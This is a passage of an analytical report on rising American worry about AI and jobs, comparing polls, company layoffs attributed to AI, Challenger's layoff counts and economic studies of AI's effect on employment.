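The safest way to follow opinion is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that technology will make own job obsolete (Gallup) | 20%, August 2025 | 27%, August 2026 |
| Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (Quinnipiac University) | 21%, April 2025 | 30%, March 2026 |
| AI will decrease job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
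| AI will lead to fewer U.S. jobs (Pew Research Center) | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 51%, August 2024 | 52%, June 2026 |

All four job questions show a rise, in both telephone and mainly online surveys. This is the strongest point of agreement between the pollsters. Household job concern would therefore probably have been lower than 53% if Ipsos had asked about it a year earlier, though we can only guess how much lower.

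It is harder to tell whether people became more afraid for jobs in particular or just more negative about AI. Pew asked both of its questions in the same two surveys, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points while general concern hardly moved, which suggests the change was about jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, however, the share saying AI does more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, about as much as the job figures. Some of that rise came from people who previously had no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%.

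The pollsters also agree that more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country than worry about losing their own. The gap was wide in the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polls, the only two in which the same people answered both kinds of question.

The surveys found different levels, and question wording matters most when comparing these. For example, general concern about AI was 80% in Quinnipiac's March poll, 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 52% in Pew's June survey. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, so people could report both, and at least 15% did. Pew asked which feeling was stronger, and its 52% excludes the 37% who felt both equally. Including them, 89% of Americans felt at least as much concern as excitement. Because the questions differed, the three figures don't show that concern about AI collapsed between March and late June.

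## Layoffs that employers attributed to AI

Reuters wrote that the poll had followed a wave of AI-related job cuts and named one employer, Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks. On May 20, 2026, two weeks before the interviews began, Intuit announced that it would cut about 17% of its workforce. Its chief executive told staff that the company wanted to build AI faster, but did not tell them that AI would take over the work of the people leaving.

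### What Intuit said

In the memo to staff, *Architecting Intuit for a new chapter of growth*, Goodarzi (2026) gave mostly structural reasons for the layoffs. Intuit had too many layers of management and too many jobs that consisted of coordinating other people's work. It was closing its Reno and Woodland Hills offices to bring teams together. It was also removing jobs that overlapped between TurboTax and Credit Karma, a personal finance service it owns, and spending less on some products, including the email marketing service Mailchimp.

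Goodarzi discussed AI in the memo as a product. He wrote that one of Intuit's three priorities was to "scale our AI-native platform", and that the company was moving resources toward those priorities. Some of the money saved may therefore have gone to AI, but he didn't say how much, or how many jobs were cut for that purpose.

Intuit insisted that it wasn't replacing anyone through automation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026). eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech's AI Restructuring Wave* (2026) also reported that the company said AI was not to blame for the layoffs.

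It is unclear how much AI contributed to the loss of some jobs at Intuit. Estrada (2026), in *Intuit CFO on why the company is simplifying its structure*, reported that the company had looked at roles such as project management and business operations. Sandeep Aujla, the CFO, said these were less necessary in a flatter organization. AI may also have made such roles easier to give up, since it can track deadlines and write status reports, but Aujla's explanation didn't depend on that.

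Intuit's revenue for the quarter that ended in April was $8.6 billion, 10% more than a year earlier, so the company was not obviously short of money either. But Estrada noted that investors were worried AI agents would disrupt the kind of software Intuit sells. Intuit may have cut costs because it feared competition from AI, even if AI did none of its own employees' work, but this is a guess.

Reuters' description of the case changed slightly over three weeks. *Exclusive-Intuit to cut 17% of global jobs to streamline operations, memo shows* (2026) described Intuit as one of a growing number of companies cutting jobs, some of which blamed efficiencies brought by AI. By June 10, Reuters was using Intuit as its example of "AI-related job cuts", and many readers will have pictured software doing the work of 3,000 people, which Intuit had denied.

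### Other large cuts between January and June

Some employers said AI now did the work of the people they laid off. Others were moving money from salaries to AI investment, or were reorganizing and mentioned AI in passing. Block, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft made some of the largest cuts or buyout offers of the period and gave very different explanations.

| Company | Date (2026) | Size | What the company said about AI |
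|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 28 | About 16,000 roles | Nothing in the memo; the aim was less bureaucracy |
| Block | February 26 | Over 4,000 jobs, more than 40% of staff | AI tools let a much smaller team do more |
| Oracle | From March 31 | 21,000 fewer employees in the year to May 31 (13%) | AI was one of several reasons |
| Meta | April 23 | About 8,000 jobs, 10% of staff | Cuts would help offset "other investments" |
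| Microsoft | April 23 | About 8,750 people eligible to leave | Voluntary retirement, not a layoff |
| Intuit | May 20 | About 3,000 jobs, 17% of staff | AI was a product priority; it replaced nobody |

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is the clearest case of an employer saying that AI does work its employees used to do. In a letter included in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that a "significantly smaller team" using the company's AI tools could do more and do it better. Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

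Amazon's memo of January 28 doesn't mention AI. Amazon (2026) said it was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and that some teams were finishing changes that others had completed in October. But the October cuts of 14,000 jobs were attributed partly to AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*. Anyone who sorts layoffs by stated reason could therefore put two rounds of the same reorganization in different categories.

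Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned to lay off about 8,000 workers and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). In its memo, Meta mentioned offsetting "the other investments we're making", which Fortune (2026) took as an allusion to AI spending. Human Resources Director's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* (2026) put Meta's planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

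The savings could cover only a small part of that increase. If each employee costs Meta $400,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, cutting 8,000 people would save $3.2 billion and leaving 6,000 positions empty would save another $2.4 billion. Together that is about 13% of the smallest planned increase, $43 billion. The layoffs may have been meant to reassure investors about costs as much as to pay for data centers.

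A company can cut staff to pay for data centers even if its AI never performs any of their tasks, and the pressure to make such cuts should ease when the building boom ends. If AI can do the work, however, other employers can make the same cuts, and the jobs are unlikely to come back.

Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, attributed its job cuts "in part" to AI, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Its workforce fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to May 31, and it spent $1.84 billion on severance and other restructuring costs, up from $374 million the year before, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* quotes the annual report as saying that AI technologies "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The company also listed management changes, product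 changes, poor performance, shifts in strategy and acquisitions as reasons, and it didn't break down the 21,000 reduction by reason.

Oracle probably also cut jobs partly to pay for data centers. *Oracle Slashes Thousands of Jobs While Doubling Down on AI Expansion* (Curry, 2026) described the layoffs that began on March 31 as an attempt to calm investors about the cost of Oracle's AI projects. Earlier that month, *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (CRN, 2026) cited reports that the company planned to cut thousands of jobs to help fund its data centers. The 21,000 figure is also a net change in headcount, so it includes people who resigned and were not replaced.

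Oracle published the annual report in late June, after the poll had closed. Respondents could have heard about the layoffs in the spring, but not about the company's admission that AI had reduced its workforce.

Many lists of that spring's job cuts include Microsoft, but the company offered a voluntary retirement package. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026), about 7% of Microsoft's 125,000 U.S. employees were eligible. That is about 8,750 people, but the figure doesn't show how many accepted the offer and left.

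Amazon, Block, Meta and Intuit together announced about 31,000 job cuts worldwide. Only Block, which announced a little over 4,000 of them, said plainly that AI allowed fewer people to do the work.

### How Challenger compiles its count

The most often quoted figure for AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts announced by U.S.-based employers and sorts them by industry, state and the reason employers gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

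According to CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, the count covers corporate layoff announcements and draws on state labor departments' data on mass layoffs. Larger employers generally have to notify the authorities before a mass layoff, so these records include some cuts that never make the news. They don't include small layoffs, such as a restaurant letting two people go.

CME Group advises caution, partly because the report doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. For example, Blumenfeld (2026) notes in the *Challenger Report* on November's figures that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The total can include such a plan in the month the company announces it, even though some of the affected workers may keep their jobs for another three years and others may retire before the company has to lay them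 off.

Challenger's figures rely on the reasons employers give. As Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out, they do not independently measure what caused each cut. Cuts are easier to classify when an employer gives one clear explanation, as Block did, than when it gives half a dozen, as Oracle did. Challenger's release on May's figures does not show whether the firm counted Intuit's 3,000 cuts under AI, restructuring or another category.

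### The count in 2026

In May, the month before the poll, employers gave AI as the reason for 38,579 of the 97,006 job cuts they announced, or 40%, up from 7% in January, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). It was the highest monthly figure for AI since the firm began tracking it. Employers attributed 87,714 cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025.

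Headlines about May tended to stop there. The rest of the year looked different.

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,500 | about 9% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | about 21,700 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
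| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Year to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The March figures come from the news feed on Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025). The January and April figures are job counts calculated from Challenger's rounded percentages, and the February figure is the five-month total minus the other months. The rows that cover several months are differences between cumulative totals, so they would include any revisions to earlier months.

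After May the AI figure fell by more than half, to an average of about 12,500 a month in June and July, and then fell to almost nothing. November's count was more than 16 times October's, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, so October's must have been about 1,300 at most, or 3% of that month's cuts.

Job cuts attributed to AI partly rebounded in November, to 20,992. That was more than three times the 6,280 that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gave for November 2025, but only a little over half of May's figure. Market and economic conditions were the most common reason employers gave for job cuts overall, at 33%.

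In May, technology companies made most of the job cuts attributed to AI, and financial technology firms attributed most of their 5,731 cuts to it. In November, Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer products makers and insurers were also citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). CFi.CN mentions Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate.

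This could mean that AI is starting to affect a wider range of jobs, but much of the November increase may well come from a single Procter & Gamble plan that runs until 2030. Consumer products firms announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Blumenfeld gives no figure for the company.

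A single company can account for most of the AI-attributed cuts in other months too. Block announced over 4,000 cuts on February 26, and Challenger attributed only about 4,500 cuts to AI for all of February. If Challenger included Block's cuts in that figure, they made up nearly all of that month's total.

Total announced job cuts were 41% lower through November than a year earlier, but the Trump administration's reductions in the federal workforce had inflated the 2025 total. Excluding government, employers announced about 382,000 cuts in the first five months of 2026, 7% fewer than the 411,000 in the same months of 2025.

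### The count in proportion

The federal government estimates layoffs and dismissals each month by surveying a sample of employers for its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). In most months of 2024 and 2025, the estimate was between 1.5 million and 2 million nationwide. At that rate, the 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May would equal roughly one in every 40 to 50 layoffs and dismissals.

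This comparison is useful for scale but imperfect, because JOLTS counts people who lost their jobs during the month, including those dismissed for poor work, while Challenger counts planned job cuts. Someone whose job Intuit cut in May stayed on the payroll until July 31, so JOLTS would count that loss later than Challenger.

Employers gave AI as the reason for 40% of the 97,006 job cuts that Challenger counted in May. That percentage could easily mislead, because the count covers only publicly announced cuts, in which large technology companies are heavily represented. The May total is equal to only about 5% to 7% of the layoffs and dismissals in a normal month. Applying the 40% to every layoff in the country would give about 700,000 AI layoffs a month, which no evidence supports.

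But the true figure could also be higher than about 2%, because a small marketing agency that replaces its copywriter with a chatbot won't issue a press release.

The United States has a little over 130 million households. If each of the 87,714 job cuts attributed to AI by the end of May had hit a different household, they would have affected about one household in 1,500. On the same assumption, the 142,393 cuts through November would have affected about one in 900, and the 214,218 that CFi.CN gives for the whole period since 2023 would have affected about one in 600.

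At the 2026 rate, an average household would have a roughly 2% chance of an announced AI layoff over twenty years. That risk alone could concern some people, but most of the 53% presumably expect the rate to rise or think their households are more exposed than average.

The low count can't refute that expectation, because it covers only the cuts employers have announced so far. Two thirds of all the AI cuts Challenger has recorded since 2023 came in the first eleven months of 2026. If the annual number started at 150,000 and doubled every year, there would be 9.3 million such cuts over the following five years, equal to about 7% of households. This illustrates how fast a small number can grow and is not a forecast, though doubling is slower than the 160% rise that CFi.CN reports between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same period of 2026.

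The monthly figures vary too much to make any such projection credible. Extrapolating from January to May would have led to the expectation that AI would account for most announced cuts by autumn, but in October it accounted for about 3%. Extrapolating from October would also have given a poor estimate for November.

With three months left for Dorsey's prediction to come true, most companies had not announced cuts like Block's. Employers also announced fewer job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2024 or 2025.

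### The dispute over "AI-washing"

Critics use the term AI-washing for blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Block fits the charge better than the other companies. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before Block announced that it would cut over 40% of its staff, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a much smaller round of cuts. AI tools can't have improved enough in those weeks to explain the increase, so either Dorsey had been planning the larger cut for some time or something besides the tools influenced the decision.

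Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning (Kurtenbach, 2026), which other executives will have noticed. But investors may have been responding to the savings from 4,000 fewer salaries, or to the quarterly results in the same letter, rather than to Block's explanation for the layoffs. Intuit's shares fell nearly 5% on the morning it announced thousands of job cuts. Two companies with different finances are not enough to tell whether investors reward companies for mentioning AI.

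In the section of its filing on the job cuts, Block said the purpose was to fit the company's structure to its "operating model and strategic priorities" and did not mention AI. In the attached letter to shareholders, Block claimed that AI had changed what it takes to run a company. This bolder explanation carried less legal risk, because Block submitted the letter under a provision that exempts it from one kind of liability for false statements in official filings. Companies routinely submit letters with quarterly results this way, and general rules against deceiving investors still apply. Block also warned in the filing that the expected benefits of AI tools might not materialize.

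Some evidence supports Dorsey's account, though. Block's gross profit had grown 17% in 2025, so the company wasn't hiding a collapse in its business. It had built its own AI tool, Goose, and expected the cuts to cost $450 million to $500 million. Block could also have had several motives. For instance, AI might have let it manage with 8,000 people, while pressure from shareholders took the number down to 6,000.

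Economists at firms that analyze job data have a broader objection. Elena Magrini of Lightcast told Human Resources Director that there are narratives of AI replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". This is a fair answer to claims of mass replacement but weaker evidence of AI-washing. The 112,713 job cuts attributed to AI that Challenger had recorded by July were spread over seven months, in which the country probably had more than ten million layoffs and dismissals. AI could have caused every one of those cuts without a visible effect on national figures.

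In Challenger's figures, total job cuts outside government fell by 7% in early 2026, while cuts that employers attributed to AI surged. If AI had been adding layoffs to the usual number, the total should have risen, though this is only a rough test. Either the other causes of layoffs weakened at the same time, or some employers were giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

Employers cited "restructuring", the most obvious label for them to have replaced with AI, for 9,942 job cuts in May 2026, down from an average of about 11,700 a month in the first eleven months of 2025. That drop is small compared with the 38,579 cuts they attributed to AI, so there is no sign here of large-scale relabeling from restructuring to AI. However, one month of data can't settle the matter, and employers might have switched from other labels.

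The sudden drop after July is harder to explain if the count is taken literally, because AI did not become less capable in August and then recover in November. The drop must have come from a change in which companies happened to announce cuts, or in what they chose to say about them. Monthly changes in the AI figure are therefore weak evidence of what the technology can do.

Employers can also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI, such as not wanting to anger customers or politicians. Amazon didn't mention AI in its January memo, and Intuit explicitly denied that AI was the reason for its layoffs. Oracle acknowledged AI's role months after its layoffs began, in an annual report, where companies have to be careful about what they tell investors. If AI were always a flattering excuse, as critics claim, all three companies should have been eager to use it.

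State layoff notices provide a different kind of evidence, because employers write them for officials instead of investors. In March 2025, New York began asking on its form whether automation was a reason for the layoff, and in roughly the first year no employer said it was. This supports the critics, since a large wave of replacement should have produced at least a few positive answers. But employers gain nothing by ticking the box and may attract unwelcome attention, so the form probably misses some real cases.

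Employers may also be sincere but mistaken. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered, and the company started recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna seems to have believed its original explanation, and the rehiring doesn't prove that it was an excuse. The case does show that an employer can cut jobs because of what it expects AI to do, and that the jobs can return if the AI performs worse than expected.

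Some of the cuts in Challenger's total would probably have happened without AI, so the total isn't a count of jobs that AI has taken. But AI isn't merely an excuse, since Oracle acknowledged its effect in an annual report alongside less flattering reasons. Nobody has shown whether the cuts wrongly blamed on AI outnumber the jobs that AI eliminated without any announcement.

### Whether the layoffs raised the fear

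Reuters wrote that the poll "followed" a wave of AI-related job cuts, and the cuts did come first. A single poll can't show that the layoffs made people afraid, though many readers will have inferred this, and no earlier figure for household job concern has been published for comparison. News about the layoffs may be why the survey included the question.

Very few respondents can have been affected directly. Even if 50 friends and relatives knew about each of the 87,714 announced cuts, with no overlap between them, that would be about 4.4 million people, or less than 2% of American adults. Nearly everyone else among the 53% had read about AI layoffs, heard about them at work or imagined them.

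News about layoffs could still have had a large effect on people's answers. Meta's layoffs took place on May 20, the day of Intuit's announcement. Challenger released its May report, with a headline about AI driving job cuts, on a Thursday, most likely June 4, the second day of interviewing for the poll. Ipsos could compare people who answered before the release with those who answered after it. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who answer promptly differ from those who need a reminder, but it would be better evidence than the order of events. Ipsos hasn't published results by day.

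Other polls give some idea of the timing. By late March, Quinnipiac had found more workers concerned about their own jobs than a year earlier. Amazon and Block had announced their cuts by then, but Challenger's monthly count of cuts attributed to AI had not yet peaked. In August, after that count had fallen, Gallup recorded its highest level of worry about technology making jobs obsolete. In September, when few employers were blaming AI for cuts, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was at least as high as in August.

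Worry about AI seems to have risen before layoff announcements peaked, and it did not noticeably fall when they declined. This is only weak evidence that opinion doesn't closely follow the monthly number of AI layoffs, because the polls asked different questions and other alarming stories about AI had appeared by September. A slower effect is also possible, since people may remember the news from May long after the announcements stop.

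Widespread worry about AI and jobs could also affect news coverage by giving editors more reason to look for AI in a layoff story, as the coverage of Intuit and Amazon suggests. Public fear and news of AI layoffs could then grow together even in a month when few people lost their jobs to AI. Separating these effects would take repeated surveys with the same question, or experiments in which some people see news of layoffs and others see something else.

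## What employment data and workers' own reports show

The official figures looked fairly good when Ipsos was interviewing. Employers added 172,000 jobs in May 2026, well above forecasts, and unemployment stayed at 4.3% for a third month, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles these figures, also raised its estimates for March and April by a combined 93,000 jobs. But the share of the population with a job was notably lower than a year earlier, as was the share either working or looking for work.

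The job market has weakened since the spring. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. It lowered September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). After the revisions, job gains averaged 47,000 a month from September to November, compared with 188,000 from March to May.

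Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0% in November. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall when they stop looking. In November, 6.9 million people were unemployed in a labor force of about 172 million. If half a million of the unemployed stopped looking, the rate would drop to 3.7% without anyone finding a job.

None of these totals isolates AI's effect on hiring. In August the Roosevelt Institute's *September's Jobs Data Will Reveal How Worried We Should Be* (2026) noted that job growth had weakened every month since March, but described the war with Iran as the suspected cause.

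### How researchers look for an effect of AI

To isolate AI's effect on employment, economists usually start by ranking occupations by exposure. They list the tasks in each job and score how well AI could do them, whether or not employers have handed the work over. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) ranks mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed.

The next step is to compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after AI spread. Suppose that 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 worked in highly exposed occupations in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and another 1,000 in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the exposed group has shrunk by 11% to 890, and the other has grown by 10% to 1,100. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have 1,100 people. It has 210 fewer, a gap of 19%:

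1 − 890 / 1,100 = 0.19

The percentage changes in this example come from the Stanford payroll study described below, and they show why the study's 19% gap is easy to misread. Employment in the exposed group fell by 11%, and almost half of the gap is growth that the group missed.

The gap can also exaggerate how many people are without work. If each group would have had 995 people without AI, and AI led 105 young people to take a less exposed job instead of a more exposed one, the groups would again have 890 and 1,100 people. The gap would still be 19%, but nobody would be out of work.

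The method also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which hurt companies that rely on borrowing or investors' money, and many software developers work for such companies. Technology firms were also correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic. Either factor could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

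Researchers can allow for this by leaving out technology firms or by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. They can also compare workers within the same company. If a bank stops hiring altogether, it ends up with fewer young analysts and fewer young security guards, and the comparison shows no gap. A gap appears only if the bank cuts back more on analysts than on guards.

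### Young workers in the Stanford payroll study

The most influential study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in the 2025 version that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

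The three economists, all at Stanford University, revised the paper in August 2026 with data through June. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. They summarized the new results under the title *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The gap for young workers had widened to 19%, from 15% a year earlier by the same measure. It came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay had hardly changed.

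Several details suggest that AI is part of the cause. Employment declined in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. It fell for young workers in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't naturally produce this pattern.

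The pandemic explanation also looks weaker than it did. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so the later decline took them below it. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

But the new version's findings are less solid when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each firm's overall hiring. They acknowledge that their estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on technical choices. This kind of calculation, which produced the 16% in the 2025 version, is the best protection against mistaking a company's general troubles for an effect of AI. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before AI was in wide use.

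The ADP results are also larger than those from national surveys, so the firms in the sample may not be typical. A study of government records by Tucker of the Census Bureau offers some support. It found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although after adjustment some of these trends may have started earlier (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own findings early, descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

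### Other studies of young workers

Several other studies had similar findings. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Atkinson and Yamco on falling employment among young workers in highly exposed occupations. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) describes research that found the entry of 22-to-25-year-olds into the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022, with no matching effect on people already in those jobs.

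Young workers without a bachelor's degree may be harder hit than college graduates, who get most of the attention. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated with data into 2026) ranks occupations by how much their exposure has grown as AI has improved. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3% in the least exposed quarter. In the most exposed quarter, the number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15%. Customer service jobs, for example, are exposed to AI, and many people get them without a degree.

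Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about AI's effect on graduates' employment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the most AI-exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey through August and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree.

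Fairlie and Wu looked at the summer of 2026 because they thought AI use at work might finally be common enough for an effect to show. They also used a broader measure of unemployment that includes people who want a job but aren't looking for one. The graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher under this measure, but there was still no significant increase.

The two papers can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a fifth of graduates have highly exposed majors and employment among them drops by 5 percentage points. The average for all graduates then drops by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. Some of those without jobs may have gone back to school instead of looking for work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but has lower earnings in the Census paper's data.

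Neither paper rules out other causes. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thought that new research on college majors had strengthened the case for AI's role, but that the correction in technology hiring was still a factor.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were more doubtful. According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, they found that job postings for junior and senior positions in highly exposed occupations moved "broadly in parallel", and that it was hard to blame AI alone for the slowdown in entry-level hiring. If AI mainly replaces beginners, junior hiring should have fallen further than senior hiring.

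This conflicts less with the Stanford results than it seems to, because an equal percentage cut in hiring can reduce the number of young workers faster than the number of older ones. Suppose 40% of an occupation's young workers leave or grow out of the age group each year, compared with 10% of its older workers, and employers normally replace them all. If hiring of both groups drops by a fifth, the number of young workers falls by 8% in a year and the number of older workers by 2%. A general hiring slowdown can therefore look like a problem specific to young workers. But it doesn't explain all of the Stanford data, since employment of experienced workers was flat or rising in some exposed occupations.

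### Studies of the whole workforce

Researchers who look at workers of all ages have mostly found no sign that AI has affected employment. The Budget Lab at Yale University has followed the question since October 2025, when its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI came into wide use.

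One of its tests compares the shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, the high-exposure share should shrink. Another test is whether unemployed people increasingly come from exposed occupations. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported that the shares were largely steady and that exposure among unemployed people showed no upward pattern.

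Around the time of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported much the same conclusion, adding that AI was changing what jobs involved more than it was eliminating jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an update on October 14 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

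Yale's result is consistent with the Stanford study, which also found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. If they would normally make up 3% of it, a 19% shortfall is about 0.6% of all jobs, and less if some of them found other work. Averages over all workers can hide a change of that size. The test on the unemployed also misses people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation to classify.

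In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo measured exposure to AI differently, using Anthropic's data on what people do with its AI model, Claude. Across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, they found no detectable effect on employment where AI use was high, but real wage growth there was 6.7% lower after 2023.

This is nearly the reverse of the Stanford finding that employment has changed but base pay hasn't. Part of the reason may be that Edlich and Slok combined all ages, which would dilute a drop in young workers' employment. Their data also end in 2025. I hesitate to attribute the wage result to AI.

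Service workers had the largest slowdown, at 24.3%, and their pay had risen unusually fast when staff were scarce after the pandemic. A return to normal in those jobs could look like an effect of AI.

| Study | Who was compared | Data through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22-25, by exposure of occupation | June 2026 | 19% employment gap |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | Under 30, by growth in exposure | Early 2026 | Down 9% in most exposed, up 3% in least |
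| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates and other groups | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Edlich and Slok | All ages, by actual use of Claude | 2025 | No employment effect; slower wage growth |
| Yale Budget Lab | All workers, by exposure | October 2026 update | No clear link |

Evidence from abroad is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a Danish study that found no discernible effect on overall employment and a British study that found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions.

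According to the same report, writing jobs on one online freelancing platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Payroll records generally leave out freelancers, so Jennifer Schalhoub, the freelance writer who told Reuters about losing work, would probably not appear in the ADP data. The household survey would count her as employed if she still had some paid work.

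### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. There were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with a projected 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers wrote that the missing workers hadn't lost jobs but were "not being hired in the first place."

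Part of the shortfall is a decline of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023, a period in which the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other part is predicted growth that didn't happen, so its size depends on the trend line. If the normal growth rate since 2019 had been half a percentage point a year lower, the predicted number would be about 32.3 million and the shortfall less than 400,000. Slower growth of the working population could make that much difference by itself.

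The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, and they mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021-2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share barely changed in the economy as a whole. That fits an effect of AI, although those industries probably also include many of the firms that overhired during the pandemic.

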